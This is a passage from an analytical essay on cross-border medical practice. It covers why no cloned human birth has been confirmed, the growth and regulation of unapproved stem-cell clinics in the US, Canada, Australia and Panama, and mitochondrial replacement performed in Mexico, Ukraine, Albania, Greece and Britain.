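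Danger is a better explanation for the lack of confirmed births. In *Don't Clone Humans!*, Jaenisch and Wilmut (2001), the second of whom had led the team that made Dolly, warned that at best a few per cent of cloned animal embryos survived to birth and that many of those died soon afterwards. The monkey results of 2018 were not much better, as about 80 embryos produced six pregnancies and two live births. A respectable fertility doctor would not offer a patient those odds, let alone the risk of a badly damaged child. Zavos dismissed the risks, so they can't be what stops people like him, but the high failure rate may mean that their attempts don't succeed.

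The low success rate also means that cloning a person would take many eggs. At the monkey rate, each birth would need about 40 cloned embryos, and more eggs than that, because some eggs never become embryos. Mitalipov's team used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its earlier work. Fertility clinics in several countries already pay egg donors, and a billionaire could afford a great many eggs. Needing so many makes cloning expensive and means that more people have to keep the secret, but it doesn't make cloning impossible.

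Sandberg's explanation was that very few people wanted clones. Zavos said he had received over 100 serious enquiries, at a price of $45,000 to $75,000. He had good reason to exaggerate, but even that many would be a tiny market compared with ordinary cross-border fertility treatment. Weak demand is a good explanation for the lack of a cloning industry but a poor one for the lack of even a single case, which would need only one client. As Greely says, the world still has grieving parents and egocentric billionaires.

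New techniques probably drew away the scientists who could have cloned a person. From 2007 scientists could turn ordinary human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without eggs or embryos, which removed much of the medical reason for learning to clone human embryos. After CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA, was developed, an ambitious scientist who wanted to shock the world could try to alter a child's genes instead of copying them, and one did so in 2018. Neither technique helps parents who want a copy of a dead child, but those parents can't do the cloning without scientists.

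The effect of stigma is harder to judge. It clearly didn't stop Antinori or Clonaid from making announcements. If anything, cloning has become more ordinary since then, with companies selling cloned dogs and polo ponies. Greely would like to believe that the public has absorbed what experts say about clones, but doubts it. Still, stigma is presumably a stronger deterrent for an embryologist with a university post and grants to lose than for a self-publicist.

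These explanations suggest that few people were both able and willing to clone a human. Mitalipov's group could make the embryos but made no effort to transfer them, while Clonaid and Zavos were eager, but there is no good evidence that they could make an embryo capable of becoming a baby. Danger, stigma and better things to do kept the capable people out, and in countries with a law against cloning, the law probably reinforced all three. The announcements most likely stopped because they no longer drew attention. After Hwang's fraud and the babies Clonaid never showed, a claim without a DNA test was not going to make the front page, and Greely says people had stopped listening to Zavos by the late 2000s.

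Little seems to have changed since Greely wrote. As of October 2026, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, no credible team is publicly known to be attempting one, and there is still no worldwide treaty. In 2007 Brendan Tobin, who co-wrote the United Nations University study, told Inter Press Service that human clones were "absolutely inevitable" and would probably be sharing the planet with us soon. He was wrong about the timing, though nineteen years is too short to rule out human clones eventually.

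### How much the silence proves

Someone may have tried and failed in secret. The world knows about Zavos's four patients only because he invited a film crew. If he hadn't, the women would have looked like any others whose fertility treatment didn't work.

The record can't rule out several hidden attempts, because they could easily all have failed. If each cloned human embryo had the same chance of a live birth as the monkey embryos of 2018, about 2.5%, the chance that 11 transferred embryos would produce no baby would be 0.975^11, or about 76%. Five separate attempts of that size would all fail about a quarter of the time. The true rate for humans is unknown, but with the methods of 2009 it was surely lower, which would make failure more likely.

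A hidden success is less likely, but possible. A cloned child would look like a younger twin of the person cloned, which people might mistake for a strong family resemblance. But the doctors, donors and surrogates would all have to stay quiet, and those who have talked about cloning in public mostly wanted the credit.

Until 2013 nobody had shown that they could grow a cloned human embryo for even a week, so the lack of a confirmed cloned baby in the sixteen years after Dolly reflects the difficulty of the work more than anyone's restraint. Only the thirteen years since then test whether people will leave cloning alone when they might be able to do it.

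For those years, the lack of reports is strongest as evidence against a trade in cloning. A clinic that wanted to sell cloning to foreigners, as others sell surrogacy or egg donation, would have to advertise, and its customers would expect to see cloned babies. More than a hundred countries had no ban when the United Nations University counted, and no such clinic is known to have opened in any of them.

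## Travel for unapproved stem-cell treatments

Clinics that sell unapproved stem-cell injections have many customers, unlike the would-be cloners, who had few and, as far as anyone can tell, never had a method that worked. The injections don't require a difficult technique. Many clinics take cells from a patient's fat or bone marrow, process them a little and inject them back. At first, patients from rich countries travelled for these injections, often to China, India or Thailand. Clinics then opened in the rich countries too, and by 2021 the United States had more than 2,700 of them.

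### What the clinics sell

Stem cells can renew themselves and develop into other kinds of cell. Embryonic stem cells can become any tissue, but adult ones are limited by the tissue they come from, so a blood stem cell makes only blood cells. Clinics mostly use adult cells from the patient or cells from donated umbilical cords and placentas. *The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner, 2021) found that 45% of American businesses selling unapproved stem-cell treatments offered cells from the patient's bone marrow, 30% from the patient's fat and 24% from umbilical cords. About 15% didn't say what kind of cells they used.

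Of these businesses, 85% claimed to relieve pain and 47% claimed to treat orthopaedic problems such as bad joints. Fewer advertised treatments for neurological diseases, erectile dysfunction or ageing. Thirty-seven offered to treat Alzheimer's disease, and 23 marketed injections for children, including those with autism or cerebral palsy. Only 56 of the 1,480 businesses published a price. The median was $4,000 and the highest was $28,000. Most patients have to pay for treatment themselves.

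Few stem-cell treatments have been proven to work. The main ones are transplants of blood-forming stem cells, such as bone-marrow transplants, for blood cancers and other blood disorders. *The involvement of Canadian physicians* lists only one other product with even conditional approval in Canada, for a complication called graft-versus-host disease in children. Some new treatments do prove effective. According to the legal scholars Pike, Chirba and Aaron, two clinical studies showed that a gene-based therapy using stem cells helped people with Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal inherited disease, and the FDA approved it in December 2025.

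Autism treatments show why regulators want controlled trials. Several clinics cite an early Duke University study in which 25 autistic children received infusions of cord blood and seemed to improve. But a larger trial with 180 children found no significant improvement in core symptoms compared with a placebo, according to The Week's *Unproven, experimental stem cell treatments for autistic children are on the rise*. Many children change over a few months anyway, so without a comparison group, parents can't tell whether the cells caused the change.

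The seller of an unapproved treatment, unlike the seller of a banned one, can make it legal by producing evidence. No federal law forbids stem-cell injections for arthritis as such. A company that wants to sell them as a drug must first show in clinical trials that they are safe and effective, and it can legally give them to volunteers in an authorised trial. A company that sells them without approval breaks the law, but patients who buy them do not.

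The American rules also have exceptions, which clinics have used for years. According to RAPS (2019), a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, cells may not need approval if the clinic has only minimally processed them and uses them for the same basic function as before, or if a surgeon removes and returns them in one procedure. FDA's *Dynamic Stem Cell Therapy* (2026), a letter to a Nevada clinic, explains why the clinic's umbilical cord product did not qualify. The agency reasoned that the cord is a tube, and making it injectable changes it too much to count as minimal processing. The product was therefore a drug, and the clinic had no approval to sell it.

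### How many clinics there are

Nobody keeps a register of these clinics, so researchers count them through their websites. Turner and a colleague found 351 American businesses with 570 clinics in 2016. By 31 March 2021, Turner had found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics, including 347 clinics in California, 333 in Florida and 310 in Texas.

Some of that increase came from better searching. Turner used more search terms in the later count, as well as map searches and automatic alerts for new businesses. But the alerts also picked up announcements from companies that had just opened, and he concluded that the market had grown substantially. The effects of better searching and real growth are hard to separate. *Characterizing Direct-to-Consumer Stem Cell Businesses in the Southwest United States* reports a 2017 search that found 41 businesses beyond the 128 that the 2016 survey had listed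 in six states. The researchers searched with the names of states and large cities, and couldn't say how many of the 41 were new and how many the first survey had missed.

International counts are more limited. Turner wrote in 2021 that studies of online advertising had found more clinics in the United States than in any other country, including the early destinations for stem-cell travel. Two narrower surveys also found the most sellers in the United States. *Businesses marketing purported stem cell treatments and exosome therapies for COVID-19*, by Turner and others, counted 60 clinics selling stem cells or exosomes, which are particles that cells release, as treatments for COVID-19, including 24 in the United States, 22 in Mexico, four in Ukraine and two in the Cayman Islands. *Uncovering the gray zone* used Google in 2022 to find 114 sellers of exosomes and similar products, with 34 in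 the United States, followed by 10 in Mexico, eight in the United Arab Emirates and seven in Malaysia.

None of the 114 was in China, a country once known for stem-cell clinics, probably because Google is blocked there and the search missed them. Website counts also leave out clinics that find patients by word of mouth, and a chiropractor who gives an occasional injection counts the same as a large centre full of foreign patients. The counts therefore show fairly well where sellers advertise, but they are a poor guide to how many people have the treatment or how far they travel for it.

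Even so, the American figures are too large to be explained by the search method alone. Canada went through a similar change. Earlier research had described Canadians as going abroad for unproven stem-cell treatments, but by 2018 Turner had found 30 companies selling them in Canada, according to the University of Minnesota, where he then worked. Patients now also travel to the United States for treatment. In Mother Jones' *RFK Jr. wants to end the “war” on unproven treatments* (2026), a man from Toronto says he spent $28,000 at a Florida clinic on treatment for a hereditary eye disease, without any benefit.

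### Harm to patients

Doris Tyler of Florida had macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina, but she could still see well enough to cook and clean. In September 2016 she paid $8,900 for a clinic in Georgia to inject her own stem cells into her eyes. One retina detached within a month, then the other detached too, and by December she was permanently blind. She sued the Cell Surgical Network, the company the clinic belonged to, and settled out of court.

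The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research charity that also paid for Turner's 2021 count, compiled the largest collection of such cases. It found 360 reports of harm from unapproved stem-cell and related procedures between 2004 and September 2020, including infections, blindness, tumours, organ failure and cardiac arrest. Pew's *FDA Must Stamp Out Sales of Illegal Regenerative Medicine Products* (2021) says that the treatments injured more than 300 patients and that some people died.

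Nobody can work out the risk of an injection from these numbers, because nobody knows how many people have had one. If each of the clinics Turner found had treated one patient a week, they would have given about 143,000 treatments a year, and 360 reports in nearly seventeen years would be a tiny proportion. But the FDA believes that clinics and patients report only some of the injuries. A clinic has little reason to report its own mistakes, and a patient who has flown home may never report an injury to anyone in the country where it happened. Panama has a system for reporting harm from these treatments and has no complaints on record, although its clinics have been treating foreigners for more than a decade.

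The more common harm is probably wasted money. Turner also worries that patients delay effective treatments or miss the chance to join a proper trial, which is a serious loss for research on rare diseases. Almost all of this harm falls on patients and their families, so closing most of the clinics would prevent most of it.

### The FDA's grace period and the court case

In November 2017 the FDA gave the clinics three years to determine whether they needed approval and, if so, apply for it. Meanwhile, the agency would act against only some offenders, a policy called enforcement discretion. Molteni (2021), in *Bioethicist Leigh Turner on the worrisome boom in unregulated stem cell clinics*, described the policy as a compromise after contentious hearings, since the clinics would otherwise have had to close or move abroad. The FDA extended the grace period to the end of May 2021 because of the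 pandemic.

Few companies used the grace period as intended. Many others seem to have concluded that the FDA was unlikely to act against them and started selling. The agency sent 14 warning letters and 24 milder ones, and wrote to another 400 businesses to say that it had noticed their advertising. Even if each letter went to a different business, the FDA contacted less than a third of the 1,480 that Turner found. Most of them were still selling when he checked again after the grace period ended.

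Progress Educational Trust's *Unproven stem cell treatment industry in the USA* suggests that two federal laws, passed in 2016 and 2018 to widen access to experimental treatments, may also have encouraged the boom. The grace period can't explain the whole boom, because one revised estimate put the number of clinics at 716 in May 2017, six months before the period began.

The FDA had to establish in court that it had the power to stop the clinics, and in 2018 it filed two lawsuits. It won a permanent injunction against U.S. Stem Cell Clinic in Florida but at first lost in California, where the defendants included the Cell Surgical Network. The California clinics made a mixture of cells from a patient's fat, called stromal vascular fraction, and injected it back into the same patient. In August 2022 a federal judge ruled that this mixture was not a drug. Citeline's *US FDA's Stem Cell Clinic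 Enforcement Takes A Hit* noted that the result in Florida had been the opposite.

On 27 September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with the FDA. The clinics asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a patient's own cells could be a drug at all and, if so, whether the exception for a single surgical procedure protected the clinics, according to SCOTUSblog's *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States* (2025). The court refused to hear the case on 14 October 2025, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The refusal mattered to far more clinics than the ones in court, because perhaps 300 firms across the country had been selling fat-derived cells, according to *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand* (2025).

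So the FDA took seven years to confirm a power it had claimed all along, and by then nine years had passed since Doris Tyler's injections. The victory hasn't visibly shrunk the market. *Terapii cu celule stem la preț de 18.000 de dolari*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, describes a 2026 investigation by the Financial Times. A Los Angeles clinic offered injections for $18,450 to a reporter posing as a patient with arthritic knees, although the FDA had already warned the clinic's owner twice. Many other clinics had also ignored warnings and carried on much as before, with new websites and vaguer advertising. Turner, who has not published a new count since 2021, told the newspaper that the market had grown despite more regulatory activity.

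### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia had much better results. In 2018 Australia put treatments made from a patient's own cells under its national medicines regulator and reinforced a ban on advertising them to the public. In 2019 Health Canada stated that nearly all such treatments were drugs and needed approval, and it sent cease-and-desist letters to 36 clinics. In 2025 American courts were still considering whether these treatments were drugs that needed approval.

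*Effective regulatory responses to predatory stem cell markets in Australia and Canada* (Ikonomou, Munsie and colleagues, 2024) concludes that targeted regulatory action can work. The study followed the online market for five years, during which 60% of the businesses stopped advertising to the public. In 2023, only 12 businesses in Australia and three in Canada still explicitly offered "stem cell" treatments, according to *Canada, Australia making strides toward regulating predatory stem cell products* (Kaiser, 2024).

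A preprint on the Canadian market, *Regulation of Autologous Stem Cell Therapies*, disagrees and judges that enforcement was too weak to stop the marketing. It re-examined the 30 businesses that Turner had listed in 2018 and looked for new ones. It also found what it calls an alarmingly vast market for platelet-rich plasma, another unproven injection, which clinics make from the patient's own blood.

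Both findings can be true. Ikonomou told Kaiser that clinic operators sometimes stop after a regulator acts and "switch to something else". If a clinic removes the words "stem cell" from its website and sells plasma to the same patients, it moves from one count to the other. Some of the 60% may have done this, or kept giving the injections without advertising them. Still, a clinic that can't advertise will find fewer patients, and plasma injections are probably safer than injections of fat cells into the eyes.

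It isn't obvious why letters worked in Canada when American clinics ignored them. One likely reason is the size of the market, since a regulator can monitor 36 clinics but would struggle to monitor 2,754. Timing may also matter, because Health Canada acted when the trade was a few years old, while the FDA announced a grace period just as the American market was starting to grow quickly.

In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency warned the public about clinics and companies selling unregulated cell and gene therapies in the European Union, though national authorities are responsible for closing them. India, one of the early destinations, has gone further. In January 2026 its Supreme Court ruled that doctors may not offer stem cells as a routine treatment for autism. Mori (2026) reported in the Indian newspaper Gujarat Samachar that the health ministry told the states in September to act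 against clinics using stem cells for diseases where they have no proven effect. The ministry accepts the therapy for only 18 serious diseases and 14 childhood ones, and offenders could face fines or lose their licences. It is too early to say whether the states will comply.

### American states that loosened the rules

Some American states have instead loosened their rules. Since 1 July 2025, Florida has let doctors use stem-cell therapies that the FDA has not approved, but only for orthopaedics, wound care or pain management. Under the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 1768* (2025), doctors must include a notice in their advertisements and get the patient's signed consent. The law excludes cells from aborted fetuses or embryos.

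Those three uses include pain and orthopaedic problems, which most of the clinics in Turner's survey claimed to treat, so Florida law now permits most of the existing trade. A state can't exempt anyone from federal drug law, and the FDA could still pursue a Florida doctor who follows the state's rules. But the doctor now has less to fear from the state authorities, which license doctors and are much closer than the FDA.

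Montana's law covers experimental drugs in general. Duane Morris' *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026) explains that licensed centres may offer treatments that have completed a Phase I trial, the first and smallest stage of testing in people. The state adopted its rules in July 2026. A company can now pay $12,500 to have a review board consider its drug, and if the board approves, the company can set its own price. In *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, Hamzelou (2026) expected the first clinic to open around the end of the year. Montana's law is formally stricter than Florida's, which doesn't require a Phase I trial, but such a trial may involve as few as ten healthy people, and about 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials eventually fail.

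Supporters of the Montana law used travel as an argument for it. Dylan Livingston, who runs a group that campaigns for longer lives, said that people who were getting an experimental gene therapy anyway might as well get it in the United States and spend their money there. "I'd rather be in Montana than Honduras," he said, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State*. This argument treats leakage as a reason for repeal, and it works only if the number of patients stays the same. The growth of the American market suggests that it won't, because far more people will drive to a clinic near home than fly to another country.

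Federal officials' statements about stem-cell treatments have softened more than the rules have. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary since February 2025, has promised to end what he calls the FDA's war on alternative medicine, including stem cells, and says that a stem-cell treatment he had in Antigua helped him enormously. The FDA still sent its letter to the Nevada clinic in February 2026 and another to an Arizona company in August (FDA, *R3 Medical Companies*, 2026). The February letter contradicts a claim, repeated by The Week in June, that the agency had taken no action for 18 months. Pike and colleagues nevertheless think the FDA will probably back away from using its newly confirmed power because of changes among senior officials.

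In November 2026, most of what the clinics sell was still illegal under federal law without approval, and no policy exempting stem cells is known. But on 30 October the health department, which oversees the FDA, announced that it would not act against pharmacies making drugs with six unapproved peptides (short chains of amino acids), although FDA scientists had urged caution. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes the conditions. The department could do the same for stem cells without asking Congress to change the law. The FDA had no confirmed commissioner in mid-November, when a Senate committee was due to vote on a nominee.

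### The argument for access

Patients who want these treatments are often seriously ill and have run out of approved options. They argue that the risk is theirs to take, that trials are slow, and that a person's own cells are not a drug in any ordinary sense. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a doctors' group, made a version of the last argument to the Supreme Court when it objected to government control over a patient's own tissue. Kennedy thinks people who want an experimental drug should be able to take it, though he acknowledged in a podcast quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society that "you're going to get a lot of charlatans" and people who have bad results.

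In *Untested, unproven, and unethical*, McLean, Stewart and Kerridge (2015) found unconvincing the arguments from patient choice and innovation used to defend stem-cell clinics in Australia. The clinics were flourishing before anyone had shown that their treatments were safe or worked, and few offered them within clinical trials. Patients with chronic illnesses paid heavily for a benefit they might never get.

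The argument from choice is strong for an adult who knows the odds but much weaker when the clinic has hidden them, as Doris Tyler's experience suggests. The clinic's representatives had told her the injections would be safe and might save her sight. The argument doesn't apply to an autistic toddler under sedation. The argument from innovation could be right in principle, because doctors sometimes discover things by trying them, but a clinic that charges every patient and has no comparison group learns very little. Panama's clinics have not made the country a centre of research, and no one has submitted a stem-cell trial to its national ethics committee since 2018.

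### Whether the clinics moved

Some businesses moved treatment abroad after a regulator intervened. Celltex, a company in Houston, multiplied patients' own fat cells in a laboratory so that doctors could inject them. After an FDA warning letter in 2012, it kept its base in Texas but arranged for customers to have the injections, the illegal step, in Mexico. A rich country with strict medical laws could also be a destination for these treatments. The XCell-Center in Germany drew patients from many countries until it closed in 2011, after a young child died following an injection into the brain.

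The Institute for Cellular Medicine has moved most often. *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama* (Solis, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute had operated in India, Mexico and Costa Rica before it set up in Panama. The paper doesn't give the reason for each move, but Costa Rica's health ministry had ordered the institute to stop its treatments in 2010, which is a plausible reason for the last one.

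Panama has since tightened its law without stopping the trade. A 2018 decree treats every use of stem cells outside established blood disorders as experimental. Panama's national ethics committee reported the clinics' advertising six times between 2015 and 2024 to the health ministry, which took no action. In October 2025 Solis and colleagues, most of whom sit on that committee, found six businesses, five more than earlier surveys had reported. The businesses charged between $5,000 and $50,000, and all six sold travel packages. Some clinics also tried to change the law in their favour, but the committee and the ministry blocked three proposals between 2020 and 2023.

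A business can sometimes move only part of its work abroad. *Ethical and Regulatory Challenges with Autologous Adult Stem Cells* (Lysaght, Kerridge and colleagues, 2017) describes informal networks of doctors in different countries who exploit differences between their regulators. A doctor in such a network could keep a practice at home and send patients to a colleague abroad for the injection.

These cases are few compared with the thousands of clinics that opened in the United States and stayed there. American clinics had little reason to leave because the FDA was unlikely to act, and a clinic that did get a warning could put up a new website far more cheaply than it could open in Cancún. The leakage reading predicts that people doing banned work will look for a permissive jurisdiction. For most of this trade, that was the patients' own country, which seldom enforced its law.

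Canada and Australia are the better test of enforcement, which seems to have reduced the trade there more than it moved it elsewhere. Most sellers stopped advertising, and there is no sign that dozens of Canadian clinics reopened in Mexico or Panama. Some of their patients may have gone to Florida, where the injections are easy to find, but nobody has counted them.

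## Mitochondrial replacement carried out abroad

For more than a decade, American clinics have had no legal way to offer mitochondrial replacement. Some people who wanted it, and a few who could perform it, have gone abroad. American stem-cell clinics could mostly stay in the United States because the FDA seldom acted against them, but mitochondrial replacement is harder to do quietly because it requires a skilled embryologist, a fertility laboratory and an egg donor.

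### Two techniques and two uses

Mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause blindness, deafness, heart problems or early death. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such disorders affect about one birth in 5,000.

In spindle transfer, an embryologist removes the chromosomes from a donor's unfertilised egg and replaces them with the chromosomes from the mother's egg, along with the spindle that holds them. She then fertilises the egg with the father's sperm. In pronuclear transfer, she fertilises both eggs first. For some hours, a fertilised egg keeps the DNA from the egg and the sperm in two separate packets called pronuclei. She removes the pronuclei from the donor's fertilised egg and replaces them with the couple's.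 Some patients object to this because it uses up a fertilised egg. Both techniques also transfer a little of the fluid around the mother's DNA, which contains some of her mitochondria.

Doctors first developed these techniques for women likely to pass on a mitochondrial disease, but they are also used to treat infertility. According to MIT Technology Review's *The idea of using a “three-parent baby” technique for infertility* (2023), mitochondria in the eggs of women over 40 can look swollen and abnormal, and some scientists suspect that these eggs lack the energy to divide properly. The mother's mitochondria are known to cause mitochondrial disease, and replacing them could spare the child from it. Their role in infertility is still a hypothesis, and the child of an infertility patient takes on the risks of a new technique without any medical benefit.

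### How a spending clause works as a ban

The FDA regards an embryo made in this way as a drug because the laboratory has more than minimally processed the cells, the same reasoning it used against the stem-cell clinics. A doctor who wants to use the technique must therefore apply to the FDA for permission to run a clinical trial. But a clause in Congress's yearly spending law forbids the agency to accept applications for trials involving embryos with deliberate, heritable genetic changes, so doctors cannot get that permission.

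*Mexico and Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* reports that Adashi and Cohen think Congress meant to block changes to nuclear DNA and blocked mitochondrial replacement by accident. In February 2016, two months after the clause took effect, the US Institute of Medicine concluded that first trials would be ethical if doctors transferred only male embryos, since men don't pass on their mitochondria. The clause prevented the FDA from acting on this advice.

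### New York and Guadalajara

The first birth came two months later. The mother was a 36-year-old Jordanian woman who had lost four pregnancies. Two of her children had also died, at eight months and six years, of Leigh syndrome, a disease of the nervous system. Her doctor, John Zhang, ran the New Hope Fertility Center in New York and had a sister clinic in Guadalajara.

Zhang's team carried out only part of the procedure in Mexico, according to his paper of April 2017, though press reports had for months placed all of it there. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano quoted the paper's account in a correction to their legal analysis. The team stimulated the woman's ovaries and carried out the spindle transfer in New York, then shipped a frozen embryo to Guadalajara, where the clinic thawed it and placed it in her womb. She returned to New York and gave birth to a boy on 6 April 2016. Johnson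 and Bowman add that the clinic's ethics board in Mexico approved the method, but that no American board reviewed the work done in New York.

The team did the experimental work in Manhattan and only a routine embryo transfer in Mexico. The baby was born in early April 2016, so the pregnancy must have begun by the previous autumn, before the spending clause was enacted in December. This complicates the usual story that the clause sent the team abroad. Zhang avoided an older rule, which required the FDA's permission for a trial. On 22 April, sixteen days after the birth, he asked the FDA for a meeting about a trial, but by then the clause required the agency to refuse.

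Scholars dispute whether the case was legal in Mexico. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano argued that the team had broken Article 56 of a federal regulation on health research, which allows research on assisted fertilisation only for sterility problems that have no other solution. The woman had already borne two children, so in their view she wasn't sterile. In a commentary on their article, Ishii (2017) suggested that Zhang might respond that no Mexican law defines sterility, that a woman with four lost pregnancies could arguably qualify, and that testing her embryos for disease would not have helped because more than 95% of her mitochondrial DNA carried the fault. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano replied by citing the World Health Organization's definition of primary infertility, which excludes anyone who has had a live birth.

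Their original argument assumed that the spindle transfer happened in Mexico, so it is weaker now that only the embryo transfer is known to have taken place there. But if they are right about Article 56, Mexican law would allow the technique for infertility, where the evidence is weakest, and forbid it for preventing disease, which is the reverse of British law.

The publicity could have harmed Mexican patients. Six days before the news broke, a committee of the Chamber of Deputies had approved a bill to heavily restrict assisted reproduction and ban all embryo research. Academics and activists stopped the bill before a full vote, but its sponsor then said she or her colleagues would seek to outlaw three-parent embryos too.

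### The FDA's letter

Zhang next tried to sell the technique to infertile women for up to $100,000. His company, Darwin Life, began screening women aged 42 to 47 whose IVF had repeatedly failed. Gizmodo's *This Controversial Doctor Wants to Use 'Three-Parent' Embryos to Treat Infertility* (2017) reported that he planned to divide the work as before, making the eggs in the United States and implanting the resulting embryos abroad.

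On 4 August 2017 the FDA wrote to him that he had promised in April 2016 not to use the technique again in the United States to support procedures abroad until he had permission for a trial, and that he was still advertising it, including as "a cure for Mitochondrial Disease". It also told him that he had exported the embryo unlawfully, because he had met none of the conditions for sending an unapproved product abroad. The FDA asked him to explain in writing how he would prevent a repeat, but did not fine him.

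The letter seems to have ended the plan to make embryos in New York. Zhang took down the Darwin Life website and said he would comply, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*. His clinic stayed open, and its next known trouble with the agency was over the screening of egg donors (FDA, *Zhang Medical P.C. dba New Hope Fertility Center*, 2022). The FDA's objections to his embryo work depended on his having made the embryo in the United States, so they did not apply to a clinic that did every step abroad.

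### Kyiv, then Albania

In 2003, Zhang and colleagues in China used pronuclear transfer on a woman whose embryos had stopped growing in two rounds of IVF. She became pregnant with triplets, but none survived. China's health ministry banned such transfers for infertility the same year.

Ishii knew of no Ukrainian rules on heritable changes to embryos. Valery Zukin's clinic in Kyiv had used pronuclear transfer to treat infertility, and one of its patients gave birth in early 2017, months before the FDA's letter. Johnson and Bowman describe Darwin Life-Nadiya, a joint venture between Zhang's company and the Kyiv clinic that charged about $8,000 to $15,000 and had a patient from Sweden. The American restrictions probably made Kyiv more attractive to Zhang and to foreign patients, but Ukrainian doctors had started using the technique without him.

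The results were poor for the women Darwin Life had originally meant to treat. *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women* (Mullin, 2019) reported that the Ukrainian clinic's own doctors had found no improvement in the chance of having a baby for women aged 37 and over.

Some of the work moved again because of war. Local 10's *South Florida couple's IVF journey leads to overseas fertility procedure* (2026) describes how Heidy Willis of Florida, after six failed rounds of IVF, found doctors in Ukraine who offered the technique. War broke out before she could travel, and the doctors relocated to Albania, bringing the egg donor with them. Willis followed them there and had twins, then returned for a third child. The technique worked for her in the sense that she has three children, but it can't be judged from the families who appear on television, because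 those who paid and came home without a baby have less reason to contact reporters.

### The Greek trial

Of the destination countries, Greece has the best data. Embryotools, a Barcelona company, ran a pilot study of spindle transfer for infertility there with the approval of the Greek authorities. Spain has no specific rules on the technique, and a scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says legal and ethical uncertainty has kept it from being used there. This was another case of specialists taking a technique abroad, though the law in their home country was unclear rather than prohibitive.

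The study enrolled 25 couples whose IVF had repeatedly failed. Over 28 cycles of treatment they had six babies, or about one for every four couples, according to *Mechanisms of mitochondrial dysfunction in ovarian aging and potential interventions*. But the study had no control group, and some couples who fail several times do succeed on the next ordinary IVF attempt.

It also showed that the small amount of the mother's mitochondrial DNA carried over into the embryo can later increase. *Three-parent baby technique could create babies at risk of severe disease* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) describes two babies conceived through the procedure as a treatment for infertility. The mother's share of mitochondrial DNA had risen from less than 1% in the embryo to about 50% in one child and 72% in the other. Hyslop and colleagues cite one such baby among the six in the published infertility series.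 By July 2025, Dagan Wells, an Oxford geneticist who worked on the Greek study, put the number of children with carried-over mitochondria at two out of seven (Callaway, 2025).

Seven children are too few to give a reliable rate, since two in seven is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 70%. But laboratory work suggests a similar risk. In about 20% of stem-cell lines grown from such embryos, the mother's mitochondrial DNA completely replaces the donor's, for unknown reasons.

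These children should be fine, because their mothers' mitochondria were healthy. In a family with a mitochondrial disease, the same reversal could give the child the disease the parents were trying to avoid. Björn Heindryckx, who had studied the treatment for years at Ghent University, told MIT Technology Review that doctors should stop using it for these diseases.

### The licensed British route

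In February 2018, Britain's national regulator approved the first two patients for treatment at the country's one licensed clinic, in Newcastle. This was more than two years after the law allowed mitochondrial replacement to prevent disease.

Hyslop and colleagues published the results in July 2025. The regulator had approved 32 women. The clinic had tried to fertilise eggs from 22 of them for pronuclear transfer, but in three cases no egg fertilised normally. Eight children had been born, and one more pregnancy was under way. In the children's blood, the share of mitochondrial DNA with the mother's fault ranged from undetectable to 16%, below the 30% limit the clinic generally uses when it chooses embryos for women who don't need a donor. The clinic had also offered embryo testing alone to 39 women with milder risks, and 18 babies were born that way.

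Three of the eight children had detectable levels of the fault, and Callaway notes that two of the three are girls, who could pass it on. In *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, Costa-Borges and Wells (2026) still question how reliably either technique prevents disease. Costa-Borges runs Embryotools, so his doubts are unlikely to come from hostility to the method.

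The British programme took ten years from legislation to published results and produced about as many children as the small Greek study. Its advantage is that the clinic can account for every patient, including those who had no baby. No such record is public for the clinics in Ukraine and Albania. The British rules also leave infertile couples with the same choice as Americans. UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT into a British couple who wanted a second child. They paid an American company, International Fertility Group, tens of thousands of dollars for access to the procedure abroad. The company's patients went to a clinic in Albania.

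### The clinics that advertise in 2026

In July 2026, *Nature* published an investigation of clinics that sell the technique to women with no mitochondrial disease. According to BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*, the investigation found websites in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine offering to "rejuvenate" older women's eggs for more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. It found no high-quality study supporting the claim. Costa-Borges himself cautioned that the Greek study was small and had no control group. A British fertility counsellor told BioNews that more patients were asking her about the technique, thinking it was similar to a common way of injecting sperm into eggs.

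The number of countries has grown since 2016, and none of the four is known for developing the technique. The number of patients these clinics treat is unknown. A website costs little, so some of them may have treated hardly anyone.

### Should the United States lift the clause?

Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that the American position harms patients and children. In her view, recent studies show that the technique can help women with poor-quality eggs and repeated IVF failures, but the spending clause keeps them from getting it legally at home. She expects them to go abroad, and some to do so even if Congress makes the technique a crime. She fears that parents would then go to prison and their children would grow up stigmatised. She wants Congress to drop the clause and let the FDA consider trials.

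Her claim about benefit is the weak part of her case, because it rests on small, uncontrolled studies. The Ukrainian doctors' own experience also counts against it for women aged 37 and over, the main target of the advertising. Richard Anderson, a reproductive scientist at Edinburgh, told BioNews there were "significant concerns as to long-term safety in the children born". Even the first child's case provides little evidence on this, because his parents refused further mitochondrial tests unless they were medically necessary, according to *Causes of and Solutions to Mitochondrial Disorders*.

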